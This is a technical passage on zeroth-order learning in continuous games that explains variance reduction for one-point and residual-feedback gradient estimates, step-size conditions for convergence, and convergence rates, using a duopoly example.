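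For a single decision-maker, *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?* (2025) also attributes the steep growth in the number of samples that one-point methods typically need in high dimensions to their variance. Without noise, the sphere-based estimate of Bravo and colleagues has the same squared length as the sign-based estimate when both query at the same distance from the current point. Their formulas, d_i²u²/δ² for the sphere and d_iu²/δ² for signs, differ by a factor of d_i because the sphere method queries at distance δ and the sign method at distance δ√d_i.

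### Subtracting a baseline

Most of the one-measurement variance comes from the level of the payoff, which does not affect its slope. If both duopolists paid a fixed cost of 16 per round, their incentives would not change, but their profits at equilibrium would be zero. Firm 1's one-measurement variance at δ = 0.5 would then fall from 1,008.5 to 16.5.

A player can get the same benefit by subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from the payoff before forming the estimate:

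[y(X + δΔ) − b]/(δΔ_k).

As in the one-sided estimate, the subtracted term averages to zero if the player fixes the baseline b before tossing the coins. The baseline can depend on anything from earlier rounds, including signs and payoffs, as long as it is independent of the current signs.

With a baseline b, the leading part of the variance becomes [(u − b)² + s²]/δ². The best fixed baseline is the average payoff over the trial moves. In the duopoly this is 15.75, which reduces firm 1's variance to 16.25. A rough guess of b = 10 also helps, giving a variance of 148.5. A baseline reduces the variance if it lies between zero and twice the average payoff, and increases it outside that range.

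The one-sided estimate uses the payoff at the pivot as its baseline. This is a good choice, but it requires another evaluation, with all players at their pivots. Using a payoff the player has already received as the baseline requires no extra evaluation.

### Reusing an earlier measurement

Abdulla and Bhatnagar proposed a variant of SPSA for a single decision-maker that uses the payoff from the previous step as the baseline. The variance formulas explain their condition for when this helps. Near the maximum, the baseline changes the variance from about (u² + s²)/δ² to about 2s²/δ², which is lower when u² is larger than s². The same comparison holds at an equilibrium when δ is small, because the scatter from the cross-gradients does not grow as δ shrinks.

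One test used a function of five variables with a minimum value of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The squared minimum value equals the noise variance, so the formula predicts equal long-run accuracy with and without reuse. After 4,000 evaluations, however, the mean squared error was 0.0147 with reuse and 0.0492 without it. The formula applies after many steps near the optimum, so it may not hold for a run of this length.

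*A New One-Point Residual-Feedback Oracle For Black-Box Learning and Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies the same idea with Gaussian directions and calls it residual feedback. It shows that, for a convex function with bounded slope and exact evaluations, residual feedback needs on the order of ε⁻² steps to get within ε of the optimal value. Two-evaluation methods need the same order of steps, while the conventional one-measurement method needs order ε⁻⁴. With independent noise in each evaluation, the bound for residual feedback also becomes ε⁻⁴. This fits the variance formulas, because subtracting an old payoff removes the payoff's level but not the noise.

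Two-evaluation methods can avoid this loss if the same random shock affects both measurements and cancels. Zhang and colleagues note that many analyses assume a shared shock, and that this is often unrealistic. In reinforcement learning, for example, this would require applying the same sequence of disturbances to the system twice.

*Boosting One-Point Derivative-Free Online Optimization via Residual Feedback* (2020) extends residual feedback to objectives that change from round to round. A player in a game has a similar problem, because the payoff from each action changes whenever the other players change their actions.

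### Residual feedback in games

Huang and Hu (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Learning in Continuous Games via Residual Pseudogradient Estimates*, applied residual feedback to games. In round n, player i's estimate is

(d_i/δ_n)[u_i(x̂_n) − u_i(x̂_{n−1})]z_{i,n},

where x̂_n is the profile that the players actually play and z_{i,n} is player i's direction, drawn from the unit sphere. Each round gives every player one new payoff.

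The old payoff is only a baseline, and the players fix their new pivots before drawing their new directions, so any change in the pivots since the last round adds scatter but no bias. Bravo and colleagues' objection to two-evaluation methods, that the other players may move between the evaluations, therefore does not apply here. Players do not need to pair their rounds, although Huang and Hu's algorithms still have everyone update once per round.

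Their first algorithm combines this estimate with optimistic mirror descent, a method in which players look ahead before they measure. In each round, every player does the following.

1. The player takes a step from the pivot along the previous round's gradient estimate, which gives a look-ahead point.
2. The player draws a direction, moves the look-ahead point slightly inward so that the trial move is feasible, and plays the resulting point plus the trial move.
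3. The player subtracts the last round's payoff from the new one and forms the gradient estimate.
4. The player returns to the pivot and takes a step from there along the new estimate, which gives the next pivot.

The second algorithm, reflected mirror descent, finds the look-ahead point without a gradient. With Euclidean distance, that point is 2X_n − X_{n−1}, which repeats the pivot's last step from X_n. This saves some computation, but the point can lie outside the original action set, so the payoffs have to be defined on a slightly larger set.

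Huang and Hu prove that the variance stays bounded if the step size γ_n and query radius δ_n both decrease to zero, the step sizes have an infinite sum, and γ_n/δ_n tends to zero. The last condition prevents a feedback loop. The difference between two successive payoffs is at most a constant times the distance between the two profiles played. Part of that distance comes from the trial moves and is proportional to δ_n, so it stays bounded after the player divides by δ_n. The rest comes from the movement of the pivots and look-ahead points, which is proportional to γ_n times recent gradient estimates. Dividing this part by δ_n leaves a factor of γ_n/δ_n, so large estimates could lead to large estimates in the next round if that ratio were not small.

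In a simplified version of the duopoly without look-ahead points, firm 1's new estimate near equilibrium includes firm 2's last one, multiplied by about 4γ/δ. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8, and the effect of a large estimate fades. If δ is 0.05 instead, the factor is 8, and the firms' estimates initially grow from round to round. Huang and Hu's proof requires the corresponding factors to become small enough that the recursion for the squared estimates is stable, which happens eventually if γ/δ tends to zero.

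The bound on the variance is a constant and does not shrink near equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give a stronger bound for a single decision-maker with a smooth function. Apart from the feedback term, its terms are proportional to the squared gradient and to δ², and both go to zero at an interior optimum. In a game, the corresponding gradient contains derivatives with respect to every player's actions, so the cross-gradients keep the scatter above zero.

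The next table compares the variance of firm 1's different estimates at the duopoly equilibrium. The two rows that reuse payoffs assume that the pivots and δ stay fixed from round to round, so they leave out the feedback effect.

| Estimate | New payoffs per estimate | δ = 0.5, no noise | δ = 0.05, no noise | δ = 0.5, s² = 1 | δ = 0.05, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-measurement | 1 | 1,008.5 | 102,384 | 1,012.5 | 102,784 |
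| Residual feedback | 1 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 832 |
| Baseline of last ten payoffs | 1 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 458 |
| One-sided | 2 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 | 816 |
| Two-sided | 2 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 216 |

Without noise, a residual-feedback estimate has about twice the variance of a two-sided estimate, because the rival's old trial move adds as much scatter as the new one. But it needs only half as many payoffs, so averaging two of them uses the same number of payoffs as one two-sided estimate and is almost as accurate. With noise and small trial moves, the two-sided estimate is more accurate than this average.

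Abdulla and Bhatnagar suggested averaging several past measurements to reduce the extra noise from reuse, but left this for future work. The row for ten payoffs shows how much averaging can help. However, older payoffs come from older pivots, so a long average can be a poor baseline while the players are still moving quickly.

Huang and Hu's fastest rate is for strongly pseudo-monotone games, which include strongly monotone games. With step sizes proportional to n^(−a) and query radii proportional to n^(−b), where b < a < 1 and a + b > 1, the squared error of the played actions is of order n^(−(a+b−1)). Choosing a and b close enough to 1 brings this rate as close to n^(−1) as desired. For games that are only monotone, they bound a different measure of error for the weighted average of past actions, and that bound falls almost as fast as n^(−1/2).

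These results assume exact payoffs. Huang and Hu leave open whether noisy payoffs allow comparable rates. Their proof does not carry over directly because independent noise adds 2s²/δ² to the variance of each entry of a sign-based estimate, and this term grows without limit as δ shrinks.

In Huang and Hu's main simulation, ten buildings choose how much power to use for air conditioning and share a charge for their combined peak demand. Huang and Hu added a quadratic cost to each building's objective to compare convergence rates. Both of their algorithms had less estimation variance and converged considerably faster than earlier payoff-only methods, including that of Bravo and colleagues. However, each curve averages only three runs, and the payoffs had no noise, which favoured residual feedback.

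The simulation also shows that exponents chosen for their long-run rate can perform worse early on. With two time slots per building, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 gave better results for the first 20,000 rounds than a = 0.95 and b = 0.75. The second pair overtook the first only later, although its theoretical rate exponent is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first. With four time slots, Huang and Hu found relatively conservative exponents advisable.

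In another test, they rewrote a least-squares problem as a two-player zero-sum game that is monotone but not strongly monotone. The measured errors of the averaged actions fell at about the rates they had proved. To control the variance, they advise players who get a single observation per round to shrink their steps faster and their query radii more slowly.

### Averaging several estimates

Players can also reduce the scatter by holding their pivots fixed and averaging several estimates. With ℓ independent estimates, the variance falls by a factor of ℓ and the bias stays the same. In the duopoly, averaging four two-sided estimates at equilibrium reduces the variance from 16 to 4 but takes eight rounds.

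Taking ℓ steps of size γ/ℓ has nearly the same effect as averaging ℓ estimates and then taking one step of size γ, provided the pivots move little during those steps. Small steps also let players use each estimate immediately. This helps explain why using more pairs at each stage did not improve the rate per game of Li and colleagues' averaging scheme. Averaging is more useful when updating a pivot takes substantial resources, or when a single large step could take a player somewhere harmful.

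Spall describes reducing noise by averaging several gradient estimates at each step, and also mentions smoothing, in which each update combines the current estimate with earlier ones. Smoothing needs no additional evaluations, but the earlier estimates were made at earlier pivots. Spall refers to guidelines for reducing smoothing over time so that the method still converges.

Averaging reduces variance further if the signs are chosen so that the errors cancel. At the duopoly equilibrium, a two-sided estimate is −4 when the firms' signs match and 4 when they differ. If the firms coordinate so that their signs match in one estimate and differ in the next, the average is exactly 0, whereas averaging two independent estimates leaves a variance of 8. Abdulla and Bhatnagar use this idea for a single decision-maker, taking the signs from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a table of +1s and −1s whose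 columns are orthogonal. Over a full cycle of rows, the products Δ_lΔ_k sum to zero for every pair of distinct coordinates.

In such a cycle, the signs are no longer independent from one step to the next, so using the immediately preceding payoff as the baseline could introduce a bias. Abdulla and Bhatnagar instead store one payoff per cycle, from the row in which every sign is +1, and subtract it until the next cycle begins. In their test with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the mean squared error after 5,200 evaluations was 0.0109 with this method, compared with 0.0145 with random signs and reuse.

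In a game, the players would have to use different columns of the same matrix and go through its rows together. If two players picked the same column, their perturbations would have the same sign in every round, and the duopolists would learn the cartel output instead of the equilibrium.

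## Step-size conditions and convergence with probability one

Near equilibrium, the error in a one-measurement estimate is far larger than the payoff gradient. Players can still converge if these errors cancel well enough over many steps, which depends on how the step size γ_n and the query radius δ_n shrink.

### The convergence theorem

Bravo and colleagues proved that if all players in a strictly monotone game use one-measurement estimates, the played actions converge to the equilibrium with probability one from any starting point, provided that

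- γ_n and δ_n tend to zero,
- Σγ_n is infinite,
- Σγ_nδ_n is finite, and
- Σγ_n²/δ_n² is finite.

The theorem assumes closed and bounded action sets, Lipschitz payoff gradients, and directions that players draw independently. The conditions on γ_n and δ_n are those of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Convergence "with probability one" means that the set of random direction sequences for which play fails to converge has probability zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, which would require stronger assumptions about the game.

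### The proof with ordinary distance

Suppose each player adds γ_n times the estimate to the pivot and then moves to the nearest feasible point. Let S_n be the squared distance ‖X_n − x*‖² from the pivots to the equilibrium, and let v̂_n be all the players' estimates stacked together. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains x* cannot increase the distance to x*, so

S_{n+1} ≤ S_n + 2γ_n⟨v̂_n, X_n − x*⟩ + γ_n²‖v̂_n‖².

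This is the expansion that Robbins and Monro used, with an estimate in place of a direct observation. The estimate v̂_n is the sum of the game gradient v(X_n), a bias b_n, and a random error U_n whose mean is zero given everything that happened before stage n. The inequality therefore has four terms that change the squared distance.

1. **Drift.** The term 2γ_n⟨v(X_n), X_n − x*⟩ is negative unless the pivots are at equilibrium. Strict monotonicity makes the inner product of v(X_n) − v(x*) with X_n − x* negative, and the equilibrium condition keeps the inner product of v(x*) with X_n − x* at or below zero.
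2. **Bias.** The term 2γ_n⟨b_n, X_n − x*⟩ is at most 2Bγ_nδ_n for some constant B, because the bias is of order δ_n and the action set is bounded.
3. **Random error.** The term 2γ_n⟨U_n, X_n − x*⟩ averages to zero.
4. **Size of the step.** Player i's estimate has length d_i|u_i|/δ_n, where d_i is the number of coordinates in the player's action. The term γ_n²‖v̂_n‖² is therefore at most V²γ_n²/δ_n², where V² adds up d_i² times the largest possible squared payoff of each player.

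Writing E_n for the average given the history up to stage n, these bounds give

E_n[S_{n+1}] ≤ S_n + 2γ_n⟨v(X_n), X_n − x*⟩ + 2Bγ_nδ_n + V²γ_n²/δ_n².

The last two terms have a finite sum over all stages. We can therefore add to S_n everything these terms can still contribute from stage n onward. The result never rises on average from one stage to the next, so it is a supermartingale. Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability one. The remaining contributions shrink to zero, so S_n also converges with probability one.

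This shows only that the distance converges. The pivots could still circle the equilibrium at a distance of 2, say. To rule this out, suppose that they stay outside some small ball around x*. Outside the ball, the inner product ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ is at most −c for some positive c, because v is continuous and the action set is closed and bounded. The drift therefore adds at most −2cΣγ_n to the squared distance, and this tends to minus infinity. The bias and step-size terms have finite sums, and so do the random errors, because their variances add up to at most a multiple of Σγ_n²/δ_n². The squared distance would eventually be negative, which is impossible. The pivots must therefore come arbitrarily close to x* again and again, and since S_n converges, its limit is zero. The played actions lie within a multiple of δ_n of the pivots, so they converge as well.

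If Σγ_n were finite, the players could stop short of equilibrium. For example, with step sizes of 0.1/n² and exact gradients, duopolists who start at outputs of 1 and 7 end up near 1.47 and 6.53, although the equilibrium output is 4 each. If δ_n stayed at a fixed δ, their pivots could still reach 4, but the firms would keep playing δ above or below it. In the proof, the finite sum Σγ_nδ_n limits how much bias can add to the squared distance from equilibrium, and the finite sum Σγ_n²/δ_n² does the same for noise.

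The same proof works if the game is strictly monotone only after we multiply each player's part of the inner product by a positive weight λ_i, because we can apply the same weights in S_n. Bravo and colleagues need this for auctions that divide a resource in proportion to the bids. Bidder i's weight is then 1/g_i, where g_i is the bidder's gain from a unit of the resource. Bidders do not need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

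### Mirror descent

The theorem also covers mirror descent. The ordinary update chooses the feasible action x that maximises γ_n⟨v̂_n, x⟩ − ½‖x − X_n‖². Mirror descent replaces ½‖x − X_n‖² with a Bregman divergence D(x, X_n), which is the gap at x between a strongly convex function h and its tangent at X_n. If h is half the squared length, mirror descent is the same as the ordinary update. For a bidder who splits a budget into shares x_j, a common choice of h is Σx_j log x_j. The bidder then multiplies each share by the exponential of γ_n times its estimated gradient, and rescales the shares so they sum to one. Suppose a bidder puts 1% of the budget on one of two resources, and γ_n times the estimate is −0.2 for that resource and 0 for the other. The ordinary update cuts the share to zero, while the exponential update cuts it to about 0.8%. In the proof, D(x*, X_n) replaces half the squared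 distance. The only new requirement is that D(x*, X_n) tends to zero whenever X_n tends to x*.

### Which schedules qualify

Suppose γ_n is proportional to n^(−p) and δ_n to n^(−q), with p and q positive. The sum of n^(−s) over all n is finite exactly when s > 1. The step sizes therefore have an infinite sum if p ≤ 1, the bias condition requires p + q > 1, and the noise condition requires 2p − 2q > 1, or p − q > 1/2. Adding the last two inequalities gives p > 3/4. For any p with 3/4 < p ≤ 1, q must lie between 1 − p and p − 1/2.

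The pair p = 1 and q = 1/3 satisfies the conditions, since the bias sum and the noise sum are both proportional to the sum of n^(−4/3), which converges to about 3.6. Bravo and colleagues favour this pair because bias and noise decay at the same rate when q = p/3.

Practitioners often use schedules that decay much more slowly. Johns Hopkins APL's *Matlab Code*, a page with a program for choosing SPSA's settings, gives step sizes of a/(k + 1 + A)^0.602 and query radii of c/(k + 1)^0.101, where k counts the steps from zero. It credits a 1998 paper by Spall for the guidelines on a, A and c, and recommends refining the values by experiment. In the notes to such a program, Spall (1999) says that 0.602 is commonly paired with 0.101. These schedules are attractive because the steps stay large for longer. With a = 1 and A = 0, Spall's step sizes add up to 10 after about 50 steps, whereas steps of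 1/n take more than 12,000.

Spall's exponents fail the bias condition, because 0.602 + 0.101 is only 0.703. With p = 0.602, no q satisfies both the bias and noise conditions, since that requires p > 3/4. Smoother payoffs with an interior bias of order δ² would relax the bias condition to p + 2q > 1, but the exponents give only 0.804. They barely meet the noise condition, since 0.602 − 0.101 is 0.501. For the same constants, the noise sum is about 500, and the first million steps contribute only about 14.

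### Following the continuous dynamics

Play may still converge when the bias condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The differential-equation method, which Spall used to prove convergence for a single decision-maker, requires a weaker condition on the bias.

The idea is to place each pivot X_n on a time axis at γ_1 + … + γ_n and join successive pivots with straight lines. Each update moves the pivots by γ_n v̂_n in a time of about γ_n, so their velocity is about v̂_n. As the steps shrink, more and more updates fit into each unit of time, and their random errors average out. The path should then follow the continuous gradient dynamics

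dx/dt = v(x).

In the duopoly, the solution that starts at (1, 7) is (4 − 3e^(−t), 4 + 3e^(−t)), so by time 3 both firms are within 0.15 of equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a precise version of this idea, due to Michel Benaïm. Take a time window of any fixed length and compare the players' path with the exact solution that starts from the same point. The largest gap between them in the window must tend to zero as the window moves to later times. They show that this holds if γ_n and the bias tend to zero and the sum of

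γ_n^(1+r/2) M_n^r

is finite for some r of at least 2, where M_n^r bounds the average of ‖v̂_n‖^r.

If payoffs are bounded, one-measurement estimates are at most a constant divided by δ_n, so any r is allowed. The terms of the sum are of order n to the power −[p + r(p/2 − q)]. When p > 2q, a large enough r makes the bracketed expression greater than 1. The condition p > 2q is the weaker one of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, and it does not limit the accumulated bias. If payoffs also carry noise with finite variance but no higher finite moments, only r = 2 is allowed, and the condition becomes p − q > 1/2 again.

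| p | q | p + q > 1 | p − q > 1/2 | p > 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.602 | 0.101 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | no | no | yes |

Spall's exponents meet the weaker condition, since 0.602 is well above 0.202. But a path can follow the dynamics closely and still diverge to infinity, or approach a cycle if the game has one. To prove that play converges, one must also show that the path stays bounded and that the dynamics can settle only at the equilibrium. Strict monotonicity guarantees the second, because the squared distance to x* falls along every solution that is not already at x*.

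In the general template of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, players keep a running total of their gradient estimates and convert it into an action. This total has to stay bounded, which can fail even when the actions are bounded. For a duopolist with capacity for only 3 units, the payoff gradient at equilibrium is 1.5, so the total grows forever although output stays at 3. For interior equilibria, they prove boundedness when the game gradient, outside some bounded region, never points away from a fixed point inside it, but the proof requires finite bias and noise sums. Their convergence theorem for strictly monotone games, which also covers equilibria on the boundary, likewise requires q to lie between 1 − p and p − 1/2. This again excludes Spall's exponents, though the theorem extends that of Bravo and colleagues to unbounded action sets.

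A local result also holds for equilibria at which ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ is negative only for nearby x. If players start close enough to such an equilibrium and use small enough steps, play converges to it with probability as near to one as desired. In general, this probability cannot be exactly one, because a few unlucky draws could carry the pivots out of the region where the equilibrium attracts them.

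### Doing without the bias sum

When players project their pivots onto closed and bounded action sets, the pivots stay bounded. A short argument then gives convergence without requiring the bias sum to be finite. The argument follows directly from the inequality for S_{n+1} and is not a published theorem about games.

For any small ε > 0, whenever S_n is at least ε, the drift is at most −2cγ_n for some positive c, which may depend on ε. The bias term is at most 2Bγ_nδ_n, and since δ_n tends to zero, it eventually cancels less than half of the drift. If Σγ_n²/δ_n² is finite, the random errors and the step-size terms have convergent sums, so from some stage onward they add less than ε over any stretch of play. Because Σγ_n is infinite, the drift eventually brings S_n below ε. If S_n later rises above ε again, the drift outweighs the bias for as long as it stays there. Only the bias of the step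 that crossed ε and the accumulated random errors and step-size terms can push S_n up, and together they add less than 2ε. From then on S_n stays below 3ε, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, S_n tends to zero.

This argument needs δ_n to vanish, but not quickly. It is the game counterpart of Blum's result for a single maximiser. SPSA with Spall's exponents therefore converges with probability one in strictly monotone games with bounded action sets, though the noise condition holds by only 0.001.

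### Unequal players and unbounded payoffs

Bravo and colleagues assume that every player updates in every round with the same step size, but their proof still works if player i's step size is α_iγ_n, where α_i is a positive constant. Dividing player i's part of S_n by α_i removes the constant from the drift. One firm can therefore take steps twice as large as its rival's. The same weighting works if player i updates in a random fraction α_i of rounds, as long as the choice of rounds is independent of the trial moves and payoffs. A firm that updates only after disappointing profits violates this condition. Its profits depend on its random signs, so selecting rounds by profit biases its average estimate.

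Duvocelle and colleagues likewise allow each player a separate step-size schedule if the ratio between any two players' step sizes tends to a positive limit. If one player's steps shrink faster than everyone else's, the others adapt as if that player were almost stationary. The paper leaves this case to a separate analysis with several time scales.

The assumption of bounded payoffs matters more for one-measurement estimates than for two-sided ones. If the duopoly has no capacity limits or price floor and both pivots are at 100, each firm loses 18,800. With δ = 0.5, a one-measurement estimate is then about 37,600 in size, and a step size of 0.1 moves the pivot by about 3,760 in a random direction. The true gradient of −288 would move it by about 29 toward equilibrium. Losses grow with the square of the outputs, so the next step could be far larger. A two-sided estimate there is −188 or −388,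 and either value moves the firm in the right direction. Mertikopoulos and colleagues mention a remedy that they credit to Spall, in which players ignore any estimate from a played action beyond a certain distance and increase that distance over time.

The theorem of Bravo and colleagues assumes exact payoffs, but adding independent noise with mean zero and bounded variance only increases V² and does not change the conditions on γ_n and δ_n. With exact payoffs and synchronised two-sided estimates, the noise condition weakens to Σγ_n² < ∞, because those estimates stay bounded as δ_n shrinks.

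### Constant step sizes and query radii

If γ and δ stay constant, the pivots generally keep moving in a region around the equilibrium. For a strongly monotone game, the drift is at most −2νγS_n. Putting this into the recursion of Bravo and colleagues shows that the long-run average of S_n is at most

Bδ/ν + V²γ/(2νδ²).

Reducing δ alone lowers the first term but raises the second. The best choice of δ is proportional to the cube root of γ. The bound is then also proportional to the cube root of γ, so halving the bound requires dividing the step size γ by eight.

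In the duopoly, the estimates have no bias away from capacity limits, so the first term overstates the problem, but the noise is still considerable. With one-measurement estimates, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.001, a calculation for small steps gives a long-run average of S_n of about 0.68. Two-sided estimates without payoff noise give almost the same average, 0.64, with steps a hundred times as long.

### Games that change over time

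Steps that do not shrink, or shrink slowly, are useful when the game changes. Duvocelle and colleagues study one-measurement SPSA in a sequence of games, one per round, and distinguish sequences that stabilize from those that keep changing.

Suppose the games approach a strictly monotone limit game, and the largest difference between their payoff gradients and those of the limit game falls at least as fast as n^(−r). Duvocelle and colleagues compare gradients instead of payoffs because adding a constant to a player's payoff changes no incentives. The difference in gradients acts like extra bias, so its sum weighted by the step sizes must be finite. Play then converges with probability one to the equilibrium of the limit game if p is greater than 1 − r, 1 − q and 1/2 + q. Setting p = 1 and q = 1/3 works for every positive r, so the players do not need to know r.

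If the games never settle, players can at best track a moving equilibrium. Duvocelle and colleagues assume that every game in the sequence is strongly monotone, with the same constant, and that the equilibrium moves a total distance of order T^r over T rounds, for some r below 1. The expected squared distances between the played actions and the current equilibrium then add up to at most the order of

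T^(1+2q−p) + T^(1−q) + T^(2p−2q+r).

The best exponents are p = 3(1 − r)/5 and q = (1 − r)/5, which give a total of order T^((4+r)/5). The average per round therefore tends to zero, but slowly. For r = 1/2 it falls like T^(−0.1), so after a million rounds the bound is still about a quarter of its initial size.

For steps of 1/n, the bound grows faster than T, so it is uninformative, and such steps can in fact fail. Suppose that a single firm knows its payoff gradient, θ − x, exactly, and that the best output θ alternates between 3 and 6, with each spell twice as long as the one before. With steps of 1/n, the firm's output is the average of all past values of θ. In the long run, it rises from about 4 to 5 during each spell at 6 and falls back to 4 during each spell at 3. It therefore stays at least about 1 unit from the best output, even though θ changes only about 20 times in a million rounds.

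The best exponents for tracking have p at most 0.6, whereas the convergence theorem for games that settle requires p above 3/4. Players who do not know which kind of game they are in therefore cannot choose a schedule that suits both. Duvocelle and colleagues leave open whether a method could adapt its step sizes to the game as it runs.

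## Rates of convergence when the equilibrium is strongly stable

The convergence theorem for strictly monotone games gives no speed, because the pull toward equilibrium can be arbitrarily weak close to it. A rate requires a pull that grows with the distance. An equilibrium x* is strongly stable if, for some ν above zero,

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ −ν‖x − x*‖² for every profile x.

Every strongly monotone game has such an equilibrium, by the same argument that made the drift negative in the convergence proof.

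### One recursion

As in the convergence proof, let S_n be the squared distance from the pivots to equilibrium, and let R_n be its average over all the random draws. Under strong stability the drift is at most −2νγ_nS_n, so

R_{n+1} ≤ (1 − 2νγ_n)R_n + 2γ_nκ_n + V²γ_n²/δ_n²,

where κ_n is an upper bound on the average of ⟨b_n, X_n − x*⟩, the effect of the bias. With step sizes γ_n = γ/n, the pull balances the two error terms when R_n is roughly

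κ_n/ν + γV²/(2νnδ_n²).

This is a bias term plus a variance divided by n, and the rate depends on how κ_n varies with δ_n.

Bravo and colleagues bound κ_n by a constant times δ_n, as in their convergence proof. If δ_n is proportional to n^(−q), the two terms decrease at rates n^(−q) and n^(−(1−2q)). These rates are equal at q = 1/3, so the squared error of the played actions is of order n^(−1/3).

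A 1954 lemma of Kai Lai Chung makes this balance rigorous. If R_{n+1} ≤ (1 − P/n)R_n + Q/n^(1+q) and P is greater than q, then R_n is at most about Q/((P − q)n^q) for large n. The condition on P matters in practice because the factors 1 − P/n shrink the initial error only like n^(−P). In the duopoly, where ν is 1, the squared difference between the firms' outputs falls like n^(−0.2) with exact gradients and steps of 0.1/n, so more than 5% of it is left after a million rounds.

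Players who do not know ν cannot be sure that their steps are large enough. Steps proportional to n^(−p) with p below 1 remove this requirement but slow convergence. Bravo and colleagues state that such steps also achieve a rate of n^(−1/3) when p is above 3/4 and q = p/3, but their lemma gives only n^(−p/3).

If κ_n were of order δ_n² instead, the two terms would be equal at q = 1/4, and the squared error would be of order n^(−1/2). Reducing the squared error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 1,000 times as many rounds at the rate n^(−1/3), and about 100 times as many at n^(−1/2).

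### The equilibrium of the smoothed game

A single decision-maker with a smooth, strongly concave payoff can achieve a rate of n^(−1/2) from one payoff per round. Bravo and colleagues left open whether players in a game could do the same, and suggested that a more sophisticated estimate might make this possible. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues showed, with a different proof, that the same estimate achieves this rate in games. They compare the pivots with the equilibrium of the smoothed game, for which the estimates are unbiased. That equilibrium lies within order δ of the true one, so the distance between them adds only order δ² to the squared error.

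Suppose there are N players with d coordinates in total, and let β and L again be the Lipschitz constants of the payoff gradients and of their derivatives. The proof has four steps.

1. **The smoothed game is strongly monotone.** For each player, consider the smoothed payoff gradient minus the true one. The derivative of this difference is an average of changes in the derivatives of v_i over distances of at most δ√N, so its size is at most Lδ√N. Summing over the players, smoothing changes the inner product in the definition of strong monotonicity by at most LN^(3/2)δ‖x' − x‖². This is why a δ of at most ν/(2LN^(3/2)) keeps the constant at ν/2 or more.

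2. **Its equilibrium is close to x\*.** Let v^δ be the smoothed game gradient and x^δ the smoothed equilibrium, for now on the original action set. The equilibrium conditions are ⟨v(x*), x^δ − x*⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v^δ(x^δ), x* − x^δ⟩ ≤ 0. Combining them with the strong monotonicity of the original game gives

   ν‖x^δ − x*‖² ≤ ⟨v(x^δ) − v^δ(x^δ), x* − x^δ⟩ ≤ βNδ‖x^δ − x*‖.

The distance is therefore at most βNδ/ν. Shrinking the action sets to make room for the trial moves shifts the equilibrium by at most a further δ(1 + β√N/ν)‖x*‖, with ‖x*‖ measured from the point toward which the sets shrink.

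3. **The pivots approach x^δ.** In the smoothed game κ_n is zero. With a fixed δ and step sizes of 2/(νn), the average squared distance from the pivots to x^δ is of order d²/(δ²n), if we treat N as fixed.

4. **The two distances combine.** The squared distance to x* is at most twice the sum of the squared distances in steps 2 and 3, so it is of order δ² + d²/(δ²n). To reach a squared error of ε, the players choose δ proportional to √ε and need on the order of d²/ε² rounds. The earlier bound was d²/ε³.

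The players choose the query radius δ in advance to suit a target accuracy. If they have no target, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues suggest restarting the method with smaller and smaller radii, in stages whose length is roughly proportional to 1/δ⁴. If δ is halved at each restart, each stage is about 16 times as long as the one before, and the error bound at its end is a quarter of the previous one. The final stage takes about 15/16 of all the rounds, so the earlier stages add little to the total.

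### Is the extra smoothness necessary?

Only step 1 of the proof requires the payoff gradients to have Lipschitz derivatives. Bravo and colleagues do not make this assumption, and a direct calculation suggests that players can achieve the faster rate without it, though the calculation is not a published theorem.

Let e be the distance ‖X_n − x*‖, and suppose that the bias is at most Bδ_n in length, which Lipschitz payoff gradients ensure. The effect of the bias, ⟨b_n, X_n − x*⟩, is then at most Bδ_ne. For any positive α,

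δ_ne ≤ αe²/2 + δ_n²/(2α),

because (αe − δ_n)² cannot be negative. Setting α = ν/B gives 2γ_nBδ_ne ≤ γ_n(νe² + B²δ_n²/ν). The term in e² uses up half of the drift, and the recursion becomes

R_{n+1} ≤ (1 − νγ_n)R_n + γ_nB²δ_n²/ν + V²γ_n²/δ_n².

The bias now contributes a term of order δ_n². If the step sizes are γ/n with νγ > 1/2 and the query radii are proportional to n^(−1/4), Chung's lemma gives a rate of n^(−1/2) for the mean squared distance to equilibrium, without any condition on second derivatives.

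This argument compares the pivots directly with x*, so the smoothed game need not be monotone. But x* has to lie in the set onto which the players project their pivots. If the sets shrink as in the method of Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, they contain an interior equilibrium once δ_n is small enough, but not an equilibrium on the boundary. Bravo and colleagues project onto the full action sets, and their inward shift only adds a bias of order δ_n, so the argument also covers boundary equilibria for their method.

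Their algorithm therefore achieves a rate of n^(−1/2) under their own assumptions. The original proof gives a slower rate because it replaces e by the largest possible distance in the action set, even though e shrinks to zero.

### Pivots and played actions

A trial move has mean zero and is independent of the pivot, so away from the boundary, the squared error of the played actions is the squared error of the pivots plus the average squared length of the trial moves. This added term is Nδ² when players draw directions from unit spheres. At the rate n^(−1/2), it makes little difference because δ² is of the same order as the squared error of the pivots. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the pivots and the played actions.

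The two rates separate when payoffs are smooth enough for the smoothing bias to be of order δ². The inequality used above then turns that bias into a contribution of order δ⁴ to the squared error. This balances the variance term, of order 1/(nδ²), when δ is proportional to n^(−1/6), and the pivots achieve n^(−2/3). In plain distance that is n^(−1/3), the familiar rate for Spall's method with one decision-maker. (The equilibrium has to be interior, and players should keep their pivots in slightly smaller sets. The inward shift of Bravo and colleagues would bring back a bias of order δ.)

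With those query radii, however, the trial moves add δ², which is of order n^(−1/3), to the squared error of the played actions. To minimise δ² + 1/(nδ²), δ must again be proportional to n^(−1/4), which makes their squared error proportional to n^(−1/2). Extra smoothness cannot improve this rate, because the δ² term comes from the trial moves and not from the bias.

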